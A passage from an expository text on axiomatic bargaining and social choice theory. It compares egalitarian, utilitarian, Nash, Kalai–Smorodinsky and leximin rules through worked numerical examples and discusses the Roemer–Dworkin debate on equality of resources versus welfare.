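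The characterisation uses four axioms. Every outcome must be Pareto optimal, and everyone must gain. The other two axioms involve simple convex sets, whose boundaries consist of finitely many flat pieces, none parallel to an axis. If everyone's payoffs in such a set are multiplied by the same factor, the outcome must be multiplied by that factor too. Monotonicity applies only when one of these sets grows into some other set. If we replace the requirement that everyone gain with a requirement that a fixed total be divided equally, only the equal-weight rules remain.

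We can apply this to the projects using the kite with corners (0, 0), (1.95, 0), (1.9, 1.9) and (0, 1.95). The kite lies inside the triangle in which the two people share 3.8 units, so the axioms give (1.9, 1.9) in the kite. The kite also lies below the projects, so both people must get at least 1.9 from whichever project the group chooses. This excludes (10, 1), but the axioms do not decide between the other two projects.

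Restricting monotonicity to simple sets removes its conflict with Pareto optimality. A single project is not a simple set, so the restricted axiom does not guarantee that anyone keeps the payoff it offered when the feasible set expands. Hougaard and Tvede also state that their rules coincide with Kalai's on all convex, comprehensive sets. This holds only when there are no flat stretches in the boundary. In the rectangle with sides 2 and 1, for example, their equal-weight rules pick (2, 1) and Kalai's picks (1, 1).

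Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, use a weak form of contraction independence to characterise the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule on a domain that includes finite sets. Wilkie and Conley (2004), in *The Ordinal Egalitarian Solution for Finite Choice Sets*, study rules for finite sets that use only people's preference orderings. They prove that no rule can satisfy the axioms of the ordinal version of the Nash rule on a finite domain, and propose an egalitarian alternative.

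### The maximin set as a choice under uncertainty

A theorem from decision theory characterises the whole maximin set for any collection of options, finite or infinite. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing Cautious Choice*, consider a person choosing an action without knowing which state of the world will occur. Each action has a payoff in each state, and a maximin action is one whose worst payoff is as high as possible. If we read actions as agreements and states as people, the maximin actions become the maximin set of a bargaining problem.

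The solution that selects all maximin actions is the only one that satisfies nine axioms:

- Anonymity: the names of actions and states do not matter.
- Independence of irrelevant actions: this is contraction independence for sets of outcomes.
- Weak domination: if the solution includes an action, it also includes any action that is at least as good in every state and better in some.
- Duplication of states: adding a copy of a state, with the same payoffs for every action, changes nothing.
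- Continuity: if an action stays in the solution while the payoffs converge, it is in the solution at the limit.
- Convexity: if the solution includes two actions and we add one that pays their average in every state, the solution includes the new action too.
- One-state rationality: if there is only one state, the solution consists of the actions with the highest payoff.
- Two conditions on existence: the solution is not empty if a maximin action exists, and it does not become empty when we add finitely many actions.

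The proof first shows that only an action's lowest and highest payoffs can matter. By duplication, the payoffs (10, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 1) both reduce to a 10 and a 1 in two states, and anonymity allows the 10 and the 1 to be swapped. Weak domination and continuity then extend the result to actions with payoffs in between.

Convexity also makes the highest payoff irrelevant. Suppose the solution includes (10, 1, 1). If we add the action (1, 10, 1), the solution includes that too, and therefore their average, (5.5, 5.5, 1). This has the same lowest and highest payoffs as (5.5, 1, 1), so we can repeat the argument and reach (3.25, 3.25, 1). The highest payoff gets closer to 1 at every step, and by continuity (1, 1, 1) is in the solution too. So only the lowest payoff matters, and one-state rationality selects the actions for which it is highest. With two states, the average of (10, 1) and (1,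 10) would raise the lowest payoff, so the proof uses duplication to create a third state.

For a group, convexity is a mild form of aversion to inequality. It requires that a compromise be acceptable if both of the agreements it averages are acceptable. Weak domination excludes the egalitarian rule, because a solution that includes (1, 1) must also include (2, 1) if (2, 1) is available. Continuity excludes leximin. Anonymity is a stronger requirement for a group than for one person, because swapping payoffs between people assumes that their scales are comparable, while one person's payoffs in different states are already on a single scale.

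Duplication of states is the hardest axiom to accept for a group. In a decision under complete uncertainty, it is reasonable because splitting "rain" into "rain on a Monday" and "rain on another day" should not affect the choice. Among people, it means that adding someone with the same interests as an existing member never changes the choice. In the project example, the utilitarian rule picks (10, 1), with a total of 11. If person 2 has a twin, the projects become (10, 1, 1), (3, 2, 2) and (2, 7, 7), and the rule switches to (2, 7, 7), with a total of 16. If person 1 has a twin instead, the Nash rule switches from (2, 7) to (10, 10, 1).

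Even leximin violates duplication. It ties (1, 5) with (5, 1), but if we add a second person with the same payoffs as person 1, it prefers (5, 5, 1) to (1, 1, 5). Under the axiom, the number of people on each side cannot even break a tie. This follows naturally from caring only about the lowest payoff, but taking it as a premise assumes much of what a defender of maximin for groups would have to prove.

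## When do similar axioms select the utilitarian rule instead?

Suppose two partners will win one of two contracts, with equal probability. The first would let them reach any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the second any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). If they wait until they know which contract they have won and then apply the egalitarian rule, each gets 4/3 either way.

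They could also agree now on an outcome for each case. Each person's expected utility is then the average of their two payoffs, and the possible averages form the set with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The egalitarian rule picks from this set the point (2, 2), which the partners reach by giving person 1 everything under the first contract and person 2 everything under the second. Each expects 50% more than they would by waiting.

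Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied what follows if the timing of the decision may not matter, or may matter in only one direction. The utilitarian rule meets the stricter condition in this example. It picks (4, 0) from the first triangle and (0, 4) from the second, which average to (2, 2), and it also picks (2, 2) from the set of averages.

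| Rule | Expected utilities after waiting | Expected utilities when agreeing now |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (1.33, 1.33) | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Utilitarian | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

### Myerson's two theorems

Let λS + (1 − λ)T be the set of all averages λx + (1 − λ)y, where x lies in S and y in T. These are the expected utilities open to a group that will face S with probability λ and T otherwise. Linearity requires

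F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T),

so that agreeing now and waiting always come to the same thing. Concavity requires only that the left side give each person at least as much as the right side, so that nobody ever prefers to wait. Thomson and Chun's axiom for uncertain disagreement points has the same form.

On convex, comprehensive sets, Myerson proved that every linear and Pareto optimal rule is utilitarian, and that every rule satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and contraction independence is either utilitarian or egalitarian. Neither theorem assumes symmetry, so the utilitarian rules may give people different weights, and the egalitarian rules may divide gains in a fixed unequal ratio. If the sets can have flat boundaries, Pareto optimality in the second theorem must be the weak version, because the egalitarian rule can leave utility unused there.

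To prove the first theorem, suppose a linear rule picks x from S and y from T. By linearity it picks (x + y)/2 from the set of averages of points in S and T, and by Pareto optimality that point is on the set's boundary. Since the set is convex, (x + y)/2 maximises some weighted sum of utilities over it. Then x must maximise the same weighted sum over S, and y must maximise it over T, since otherwise replacing one of them with a better point would raise the weighted sum of the average. The same argument works for any finite number of sets, and a compactness argument extends it to all of them, so every choice the rule makes maximises a weighted sum with the same weights.

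In the example, the point (4/3, 4/3) is optimal in the first triangle only if person 2's weight is twice person 1's, and in the second only if it is half. No single pair of weights fits both, so the average of the two outcomes falls inside the boundary.

Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, supplied the missing converse for two people by showing that the linear, weakly Pareto optimal rules are exactly the utilitarian rules with an egalitarian way of breaking ties. The tie-break gives each person the lowest of their tied payoffs and divides the rest in a fixed ratio, so it stops at the same fraction of every tied segment, such as the midpoint. Picking the tied point with the most equal gains from the disagreement point would violate linearity. That rule would pick (2, 2) in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and (4, 2) in the set with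 corners (0, 0), (6, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2). Linearity would then require it to pick their average, (3, 2), in the set of averages, but the tied points there run from (5, 0) to (2, 3), and it would pick (2.5, 2.5).

### Why concavity leaves no third kind of rule

The egalitarian rule is concave because equal gains of s in S and t in T average to equal gains in the combined set, where the rule can only do better. The Nash rule is not concave. Let S be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3), and let T be the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (2, 2), with equal probabilities. After waiting, the Nash rule gives (3, 1.5) in S or (2, 2) in T, an average of (2.5, 1.75). The outer edge of the combined set runs from (1, 2.5) to (4, 1), and the Nash rule picks (3, 1.5) from it, so person 2 would rather wait. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not concave either, since on the same pair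 it gives person 2 about 1.67 now and an average of 1.75 after waiting.

This happens because averaging S with a square or other box halves S and shifts it towards the box's corner. If a rule picks x from a sloping part of the boundary of S, and the corner q from the box below q, then (x + q)/2 is Pareto optimal in the combined set. Concavity therefore forces the rule to pick that point, so the outcome must shift with the feasible set.

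Suppose first that a rule picks the corner of every box where each person's utility is highest. Under contraction independence, the rule's choices define a ranking of points, and adding the same vector to two points cannot change their order. One person's utility must then trade off against another's at the same rate everywhere, so the rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities.

A rule may also reject some corners. By contraction independence, it then never picks those points from any set. The egalitarian rule rejects every corner off the 45-degree line, so its choice never has to shift sideways with the set. An intermediate rule, which maximises the total but never lets one person gain more than twice as much as the other, fails on the same triangle and square, where it makes exactly the Nash rule's choices. The limit binds in the triangle, but the square moves the outcome to a point where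 it no longer binds. The rule then returns to the limit, leaving person 2 worse off.

Concavity rules out only losses from agreeing early, so an egalitarian group can still lose a third of what it could have had by waiting to agree.

### One axiom apart

The same opposition appears when a group chooses among a fixed list of options and is unsure how much each is worth. In *A Story of Consistency*, Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023) show that the utilitarian and maximin criteria both satisfy four axioms. These require that the rule always selects something, that people's names do not matter, that only options that are best for everyone are selected when such options exist, and that an option selected along a converging sequence of problems is also selected in the limit. The two criteria differ on a fifth axiom, which applies when a rule selects the same option in two situations. Expected consistency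 requires the rule to select that option again when everyone's utilities are the average of the two, while minimum consistency requires this when each person's utility is the lower of the two. Adding expected consistency to the four shared axioms leaves only the utilitarian criterion, and adding minimum consistency instead leaves only maximin.

The three projects of the previous section, with gains of (10, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 7), show how both proofs work. If the two people trade places, the gains become (1, 10), (2, 3) and (7, 2), and by anonymity the rule selects the same projects. Averaging the two situations gives both people 5.5 from the first project, 2.5 from the second and 4.5 from the third. Both now gain most from the first project, so under expected consistency the rule must have selected only that one. Taking each person's lower gain from the two situations instead gives both people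 1, 2 and 2. Under minimum consistency, the rule can then select only the second and third projects, and continuity makes it select both.

Averaging seems more natural than taking the minimum. A maximin group selects the second project whichever position each person ends up in, although both people would prefer the first before a coin toss assigns their positions. Combining both people's lower payoffs describes a situation that never occurs, since the first project always gives somebody 10. Minimum consistency makes sense for people who know nothing about the probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. But accepting it already means accepting maximin reasoning for individuals, which anonymity then extends to the group.

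But expected consistency depends on everyone having the same probabilities. Suppose two colleagues can work in a laboratory or a café. In sunshine the laboratory gives them (1, 0) and the café (0, 1), and in rain these are reversed. By anonymity the rule selects the same place in both kinds of weather, say the laboratory. If each colleague is 90% sure of the weather in which the laboratory suits them, both prefer the laboratory. If each is 90% sure of the opposite weather, both prefer the café, but expected consistency still requires the laboratory. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos show that no rule satisfies both the first three shared axioms and expected consistency for differing beliefs. Linearity and concavity also use one probability λ for everyone.

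Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers studied rankings of utility vectors in *Leximin and Utilitarian Rules* (1978). They assumed that both levels and differences of utility can be compared between people. They also assumed strong Pareto, anonymity, a minimal equity condition and separability, which requires that people whose utility is the same in two vectors do not affect how those vectors are ranked. With three or more people, any ranking that meets these conditions either is leximin or ranks the vector with the larger total utility higher whenever the totals differ.

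A three-person case shows why no ranking lies between utilitarianism and leximin. Suppose a ranking gives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to the worst-off, middle and best-off person. In a conflict between two of them that leaves the third unaffected, the weight of the worse-off relative to the better-off is w₁/w₂ if the third person is above both, w₂/w₃ if the third is below both, and w₁/w₃ if the third is between them. Separability makes all three ratios equal to some r. The last ratio is the product of the other two, so r = r², and r must be 1, 0 or infinite. The ranking is utilitarian if r is 1 and leximin if r is infinite, while r = 0 gives priority to the best-off, which the equity condition excludes. Continuity would exclude leximin as well and leave only the utilitarian ranking.

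### Rules in between

If we give up separability, a whole family of compromises becomes available. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1994), in *Generalized Ginis and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, study rules that order people's gains from smallest, x₍₁₎, to largest, x₍ₙ₎, and then maximise

w₁x₍₁₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on x₍₁₎ gives the maximin set. Another special case adds a multiple of the smallest gain to the total, so only the worst-off person gets extra weight.

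In the running example with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6), let the smaller gain have weight w and the larger 1 − w. The formula is linear on each side of the 45-degree line, so an optimum lies at a corner or on that line. The candidates are (12, 0), which scores 12 − 12w, (6, 4), which scores 6 − 2w, and (4.5, 4.5), which scores 4.5.

| Weight on the smaller gain | Outcome |
|---|---|
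| from 0.5 to 0.6 | (12, 0) |
| from 0.6 to 0.75 | (6, 4) |
| from 0.75 to 1 | (4.5, 4.5) |

When w is 0.6 or 0.75, all points on the edge between the neighbouring outcomes tie, so the compromise jumps from one outcome to the other as w passes these values. Someone unsure whether w should be 0.59 or 0.61 therefore doesn't know whether person 2 should get nothing or 4.

Blackorby and colleagues characterise these rules for three or more people with an axiom of linear invariance and some standard conditions. *The Choquet Bargaining Solutions* (Ok and Zhou, 1997) characterises a wider class, in which the welfare function need only be linear while the order of people's gains stays the same. The weights may then depend on who ranks where and need not favour the worst-off.

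These rules satisfy contraction independence when the best point is unique, so by Myerson's second theorem the intermediate ones must violate concavity. For example, with w = 0.7 the rule picks (2, 2) from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3), and (2, 8) from the box below (2, 8). If a fair coin will choose between the two sets, waiting for the toss gives (2, 5) on average. Agreeing before the toss gives (4, 4), so person 2 would rather wait. Agreeing early raises both the total and the smaller gain, but the rule cannot compensate person 2 for losing 1.

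### Should a group want to toss a coin?

Philipp Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* reaches utilitarian rules from an axiom about lotteries. If an arbitrator's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a lottery is worth the average of what its outcomes are worth, so it can never beat the best of them. Peitler calls the resulting requirement no benefit of randomisation:

F(S) ⊆ F(conv S),

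where F may select several outcomes, and conv S is the set that S becomes when the group can use lotteries. Whatever the arbitrator selected without lotteries must still be acceptable with them.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, as Xu and Yoshihara extend them to nonconvex sets, both fail. In the notched set L of the previous section, the Nash rule selects the two outer corners and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the notch. With lotteries, both select only the midpoint of the corners. Here the egalitarian rule makes the same choices as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and leximin makes the same choices as the Nash rule, so they fail too. The utilitarian rule selects the two corners without lotteries and the whole segment between them with lotteries, so it still selects the corners.

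A second axiom requires that if the feasible set is convex, so is the set of selected outcomes. The reason is that an arbitrator who finds two agreements equally good should not mind a lottery between them. Together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, anonymity for symmetric sets, and contraction independence for sets with the same ideal point, these axioms characterise the relative utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the fractions of their ideal payoffs that people receive.

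The proof for the running example begins by rescaling the ideal point to (1, 1), which turns (6, 4) into (1/2, 2/3), with a sum of 7/6. In the symmetric set containing only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1/6) and (1/6, 1), the rule selects the last two points by Pareto optimality and symmetry. The lottery axiom implies that it still selects them when lotteries are available, and convexity implies that it selects the whole segment between them, where the sum is 7/6. The rescaled running example lies inside the set with lotteries, has the same ideal point, and touches the segment only at (1/2, 2/3). Contraction independence then implies that the rule selects (1/2, 2/3), which is (6, 4) on the original scale.

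For cases where the utility units are meaningful, Peitler drops scale invariance and requires contraction independence in full, which leaves only the ordinary utilitarian rule. Leximin satisfies all of these axioms except the one about lotteries, so for someone who compares raw utilities, the choice between the two rules depends entirely on whether they accept that axiom.

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a group with rational attitudes to risk must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for an indivisible good seems fairer than handing it to someone. Peitler answers that the coin's appeal comes from things the model leaves out: people may enjoy a fair procedure, or the coin may only be breaking a tie or restraining a biased arbitrator. To exclude all three explanations, Peitler imagines a secret coin that destroys the good with probability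 c before it can be allocated. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would accept any c below 1. With c = 0.9, each person has only a 5% chance of getting the good.

This is a strong objection to equalising expected utilities however much is lost. It has much less force against someone who cares about people's actual outcomes, since one person goes without the good whatever happens, and destroying it helps nobody. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases, as evidence that fairness does not require splitting the difference. But those arbitrators mostly settle who is in the right, which is a different task from dividing gains to which both parties have an equal claim.

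Only a dictatorial rule can satisfy both scale invariance and full linearity, because changing the unit of one person's utility changes that person's weight. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris 2018) therefore uses a weaker linearity axiom. Replacing contraction independence with this axiom in Nash's list yields relative utilitarianism. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato 2007) gives two more arguments for the same rule.

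### Ex ante efficiency or protection of the worst-off

The best argument for the utilitarian rule is that, in the opening example, both partners prefer (2, 2) to (4/3, 4/3) before the news arrives. A rule that protects whoever turns out to be worse off therefore goes against the wishes of both. Over a hundred such draws, the utilitarian rule gives each partner about 200 in total, compared with about 133 under the egalitarian rule applied after every draw.

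The argument depends on the luck being balanced. Suppose the first contract arrives with probability 3/4. The utilitarian rule then gives expected utilities of (3, 1), and person 2 would be better off with the 4/3 that the egalitarian rule guarantees. Agreeing in advance still helps an egalitarian pair, who can expect 5/3 each by choosing (20/9, 8/9) under the first contract and (0, 4) under the second. Efficiency in advance is therefore a reason to apply a rule early, which an egalitarian can do. It favours the utilitarian rule only if the arbitrator also wants the rule to choose the same outcomes whether it is applied before or after the contract is known.

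That further demand is reasonable for an arbitrator who may have to step in at any time. An egalitarian plan fails if somebody reapplies the rule once the second contract has arrived, because person 1 would then claim 4/3 instead of 0. It is also unclear when to apply the egalitarian rule, since some uncertainty always came earlier. The utilitarian choice doesn't depend on when the rule is applied, but it requires a binding promise just as much, because person 2 gets nothing under the first contract and has no reason to sign after learning that it has arrived.

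Mariotti, in *Inequality aversion, impartiality and utilitarianism*, raises a similar problem about the baseline from which we measure equality. Suppose we require that, whatever the baseline, no feasible outcome has both a larger smallest gain and a larger total gain than the chosen one. In the running example, measured from (4, −8), the utilitarian outcome (12, 0) gives gains of (8, 8), and the egalitarian outcome (4.5, 4.5) gives (0.5, 12.5), which is worse on both counts. A similar baseline exists for any outcome whose total falls short of the maximum, so only utilitarian choices meet the requirement. This matters to someone who doubts that the disagreement point is a fair baseline. But a bargaining problem specifies a disagreement point, so an egalitarian can measure gains from there.

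The strongest case against the utilitarian rule does not depend on uncertainty. Suppose two people divide 6 units of money, and each unit gives person 1 two units of utility but person 2 only one, perhaps because of a disability. The utilitarian rule gives all the money to person 1, even though person 2 would be worse off than person 1 under any equal division of it. The egalitarian rule gives person 2 four units of money, which leaves both with a utility of 4. In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen's weak equity axiom rules out the utilitarian choice in cases like this. Sen also shows that maximin violates two other equity axioms, and that leximin can violate one of them, which concerns pairs of transfers and permits some trade-offs. Other rules can satisfy all three axioms, so one can reject the utilitarian division without accepting maximin.

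## What must be known about people's utilities, and is it enough?

As the tariff example showed, changing the unit of one person's utility can change the egalitarian agreement. The same happens when two people hold a lottery for an indivisible prize worth 2 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. The feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the egalitarian rule picks (2/3, 2/3), so person 1 wins the prize with probability 1/3. If we halve person 1's utilities, that probability rises to 1/2.

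### Which comparisons each rule needs

Translation invariance lets us choose the zero of each person's scale separately, so the arbitrator doesn't need to know who is better off overall, before or after the agreement. Only gains have to be comparable, and to apply the egalitarian rule the arbitrator only needs to know which of two people has gained more. For example, if we replace every gain by its square root, equal gains stay equal, so the agreement stays the same.

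The utilitarian rule depends on how large the gains are relative to one another. With the original numbers, it gives person 1 the prize for certain. After we take square roots, it maximises √x + √y on the edge x + 2y = 2. The maximum is at x = 4/3 and y = 1/3, so person 1 wins only with probability 2/3.

The Nash rule does not require comparing utilities between people, but it does use the ratios between each person's possible gains. It ranks one agreement above another if switching to it raises one person's gain by a larger factor than it reduces the other's.

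| Rule | Changes to the numbers that leave the agreement the same |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | a separate zero for each person; one increasing function applied to everyone's gains |
| Utilitarian | a separate zero for each person; one change of unit for everyone |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | a separate zero and a separate unit for each person |

### When only preferences count

If utilities only represent preferences, scale invariance may be too weak. Any increasing function of a person's utility ranks sure agreements in the same way, so we could require the rule to choose the same agreement whichever increasing function we apply to each person's utility. This axiom is called ordinal invariance. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that for two people, only the dictatorial rules and the rule that always picks disagreement satisfy it.

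Kıbrıs illustrates the argument with the tariff example, where the candidate country's utility is t and the Union's is 1 − t. Replacing the country's utility u by √u and the Union's utility v by 1 − √(1 − v) gives √t and 1 − √t. These also add up to 1, so the feasible set is the same triangle. If a rule sets the tariff at 1/4, it picks (1/4, 3/4) in the original utilities. Ordinal invariance requires it to keep this tariff, which is worth (1/2, 1/2) in the new utilities. But the triangle is the same, so the rule must pick (1/4, 3/4) again. Only (1, 0), (0, 1) and the disagreement point (0, 0) stay fixed under this change, so the rule must choose one of them. Increasing functions can turn every strictly comprehensive two-person problem into this triangle, so the rule's choice here determines its choice in all of them.

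With three people, other rules become possible. One is what Kıbrıs calls the Shapley–Shubik rule. It starts from the disagreement point and repeatedly finds new payoffs such that, if any one person kept their previous payoff and the other two received their new ones, the outcome would lie exactly on the boundary. When three people divide 12 units, everyone's payoff goes from 0 to 6, then to 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and converges to 4. The procedure uses only the boundary and never adds utilities or compares them between people, so it is ordinally invariant. With two people, it would alternate between the ideal point and the disagreement point forever. Kıbrıs has characterised the three-person rule by Pareto optimality, symmetry, ordinal invariance and a weak monotonicity axiom.

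Weaker forms of ordinal invariance allow equality for two people as well. According to Kıbrıs, Roger Myerson in a 1977 paper on comparable utility and Alvin Roth in 1979 showed that such forms, together with some basic properties, characterise egalitarian-type rules. Suppose, for example, that the agreement has to stay the same only when we apply one increasing function to both people's gains. In the triangle, replace every u up to 1/2 by 2u², and every larger u by 1 − 2(1 − u)². This again maps the triangle to itself, but now (1/2, 1/2) stays in place, and the only other boundary points that do so are the two dictatorial outcomes. Equal division meets the weaker condition because a common increasing function never changes whose gain is larger.

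### Mere representations, or measures?

Kıbrıs remarks that the egalitarian rule treats payoffs as more than representations of preferences. Many economists regard this as a mistake. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) reports a consensus in mainstream economics that truly cardinal utility has no practical meaning, because nobody can deduce it from individual choices.

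An arbitrator may have other evidence, however. Willingness to pay makes the egalitarian rule usable, but only by counting a dollar's worth of gain as equal for a rich person and a poor one. That judgement needs a defence, and people's choices alone cannot show whether it is right.

Rachmilevitch tries to reconcile the two views by supposing that every bargaining problem involves different people, whose utilities are already on the right common scale. Adding and equating utilities then makes sense within each problem. Scale invariance becomes a principle about different groups, requiring that a person's share of a pie not depend on how intensely the other person wants it.

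Rachmilevitch then requires that each person get at least the smallest of the payoffs that the utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-loss rules would give them. For a scale-invariant rule, this must hold in any units. In the running example with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6), if each utility is expressed as a fraction of that person's ideal payoff, the utilitarian outcome is (1/2, 2/3) and the other two rules both pick (4/7, 4/7). Person 1 must therefore get at least 1/2 and person 2 at least 4/7, which are 6 and 3.43 in the original units. The outcome must then lie between the Nash outcome (6, 4) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (6.86, 3.43).

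Rachmilevitch proves that, for two people, a continuous, scale-invariant rule meets the requirement exactly when it always gives each person at least the smaller of their Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. If the outcome must also stay the same when the disagreement point moves towards it, only the Nash rule qualifies.

The result does not extend to three or more people. In that case the equal-loss outcome may not exist, and no scale-invariant rule can guarantee everyone the smaller of their utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. Even for two people, an egalitarian must give up a great deal to accept the reconciliation. The egalitarian rule gives a larger share of the pie to the person who gets less out of each slice, and scale invariance rules this out. The argument uses comparisons of utility to help justify the Nash rule, but the rule itself does not use them.

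### What utility vectors leave out

Welfarism, the model's restriction to utility vectors, raises a separate problem even if the arbitrator has settled how to compare gains. De Clippel describes five negotiations in which two people can use lotteries, and both get nothing if they disagree. All five have the same feasible set, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4).

| What they can divide | Their utilities | An agreement worth (2, 2) |
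|---|---|---|
| $4, in whole dollars | both count one unit per dollar | $2 each |
| up to $16 for person 1 or $4 for person 2 | person 1 counts a quarter of a unit per dollar, person 2 one unit | a coin toss between $16 for person 1 and $4 for person 2 |
| $4, in whole dollars | person 1 likes risk, person 2 dislikes it | a coin toss for the $4 |
| up to $16 for person 1 or $4 for person 2 | person 1 dislikes risk and has utility √m for m dollars; person 2 counts one unit per dollar | $4 for person 1 and $2 for person 2 |
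| four apples and four bananas | person 1 cares only about the number of fruits, person 2 also about the balance between the two kinds | two apples and two bananas each |

The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pick (2, 2) in all five negotiations. When both people divide $4 and value every dollar equally, their positions are the same, and symmetry is easy to defend. In the other four negotiations, the symmetry of the triangle is not clearly connected to the people's bargaining positions. De Clippel does not claim that the common answer is wrong, but sees no straightforward argument for requiring it. An egalitarian could reply that person 1 really does gain only a quarter of a unit per dollar, and so needs more money to gain as much as person 2. This reply works only if the number came from a comparison between the two people. If it is just one way of writing down person 1's preferences,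 it is no reason to give person 1 more.

### Do equal resources require equal welfare?

Many egalitarians object to welfarism itself because they want to equalise something other than utility. In two 1981 articles, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for equality of resources. The economist John Roemer (2002) explains that Dworkin's resources include the endowments that people did not choose, as opposed to their preferences. But Roemer had argued in *Equality of Talent* (1985) that the only coherent conception of resource equality implies welfare equality, and he proved a theorem to this effect in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986).

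The theorem concerns mechanisms that divide goods in a large class of economies without production. A mechanism may return several allocations, provided that they all give the same utilities. Xu and Yoshihara report that the only mechanism satisfying the following four axioms is the one that equalises utilities at the highest feasible level:

- Weak Pareto efficiency: no feasible allocation gives everyone more utility.
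- Equal treatment: if everyone has the same utility function, everyone gets the same utility.
- Resource monotonicity: if the stocks of goods grow, nobody's utility falls.
- Consistency across dimensions: suppose the mechanism has divided a number of goods, and we hold everyone's amounts of some of them fixed. In an economy that contains only the remaining goods, with the utilities people now derive from them, the mechanism must divide those goods as before.

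Roemer motivated the consistency axiom with a story about Andrea and Bob, who have 12 units of corn to share. Each unit gives Andrea a utility of 2 and Bob a utility of 1, because their endorphins differ. If they split the corn equally, their utilities are 12 and 6. But if endorphins are a hidden resource, Andrea and Bob have unequal resources, and Bob has a claim to more corn. Equalising their welfare gives 4 units of corn to Andrea and 8 to Bob.

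The theorem depends mostly on the consistency axiom, which, as de Clippel points out, is equivalent to welfarism. With enough kinds of goods, we can then represent any growth of a feasible set as growth in the stocks of goods. Resource monotonicity therefore becomes strong monotonicity, equal treatment becomes symmetry, and the result follows from Kalai's theorem.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replied that the axioms already contain assumptions only a welfarist would accept. A resource egalitarian would require that nobody's bundle get smaller when the stocks grow. Judging a bundle's size requires knowing which goods are in it, and Roemer's framework leaves out the names of goods. The consistency axiom also applies regardless of why the extra goods matter. They could be hidden causes of pleasure, like endorphins, cheese that people want to eat with certain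 crackers, or goods unrelated to the others. Scanlon thinks the most natural reason for applying the axiom in all these cases is that only utility matters.

Scanlon gives an example of what welfarism can require. If someone's religion makes them feel guilty, equal welfare would entitle them to compensation for having acquired it, although they hold their beliefs because they think them right. Scanlon suggests justifying a list of resources by appealing to interests that people share despite their different preferences, such as those in food, education and the freedom to practise a religion.

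By Scanlon's account, Roemer concluded that a theory of justice has to take into account which goods it distributes. Roemer did not recommend equal welfare. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, agree with critics that equality of welfare does not hold people responsible for their choices and preferences. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that a theory stated only in terms of utilities and quantities cannot express what a resource egalitarian cares about.

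### Tastes and skills

Dworkin holds people responsible for their tastes but wants society to compensate them for bad luck, such as a handicap or low skill. Xu and Yoshihara object that Roemer's axioms contain neither idea. In 2003, Naoki Yoshihara put both into a model in which people also work. Each hour of a person's labour counts in proportion to their skill, and a technology turns the total into goods. Two axioms express Dworkin's principles:

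- Independence of utility intensities: if we multiply a person's utility function by a positive number, the allocation stays the same.
- Skill monotonicity: if some people's skills improve and nobody's get worse, nobody's utility falls.

The independence axiom resembles scale invariance but has a different justification. The unit of utility stays fixed, so lower numbers mean that the person gets less out of the same goods, perhaps after developing an expensive taste. Suppose two people share 12 units of food, and each unit gives either of them a utility of 1. The egalitarian rule gives each person 6 units. If person 1 develops a taste that halves their enjoyment of ordinary food, the egalitarian rule gives them 8 units and person 2 gets 4, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives each person 6.

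Yoshihara proved that no rule based on feasible utilities satisfies skill monotonicity and the independence axiom together with weak Pareto efficiency and equal treatment. The proof reflects the conflict between scale invariance and strong monotonicity. If we keep skill monotonicity and drop the independence axiom, only the egalitarian rule remains. If we keep the independence axiom and apply skill monotonicity only to changes that leave each person's best possible outcome the same, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule remains, as Yoshihara showed in 2006. Both characterisations also require that the allocation stay the same when skills change but the feasible allocations do not, and when goods that nobody wants are added.

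Neither rule does what Dworkin wanted. The egalitarian rule protects people from losing when skills improve, but it also makes others compensate people with expensive tastes. The restricted monotonicity axiom protects people in few cases, since better skills usually improve somebody's best possible outcome. In Xu and Yoshihara's example where the axiom applies, people are already satiated at their best outcome.

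The conflict arises because low skill and an expensive taste can have the same effect on the feasible utilities, so a rule based only on those utilities cannot compensate for one and not the other. Yoshihara's impossibility theorem does not cover rules that use information about skills and tastes directly.

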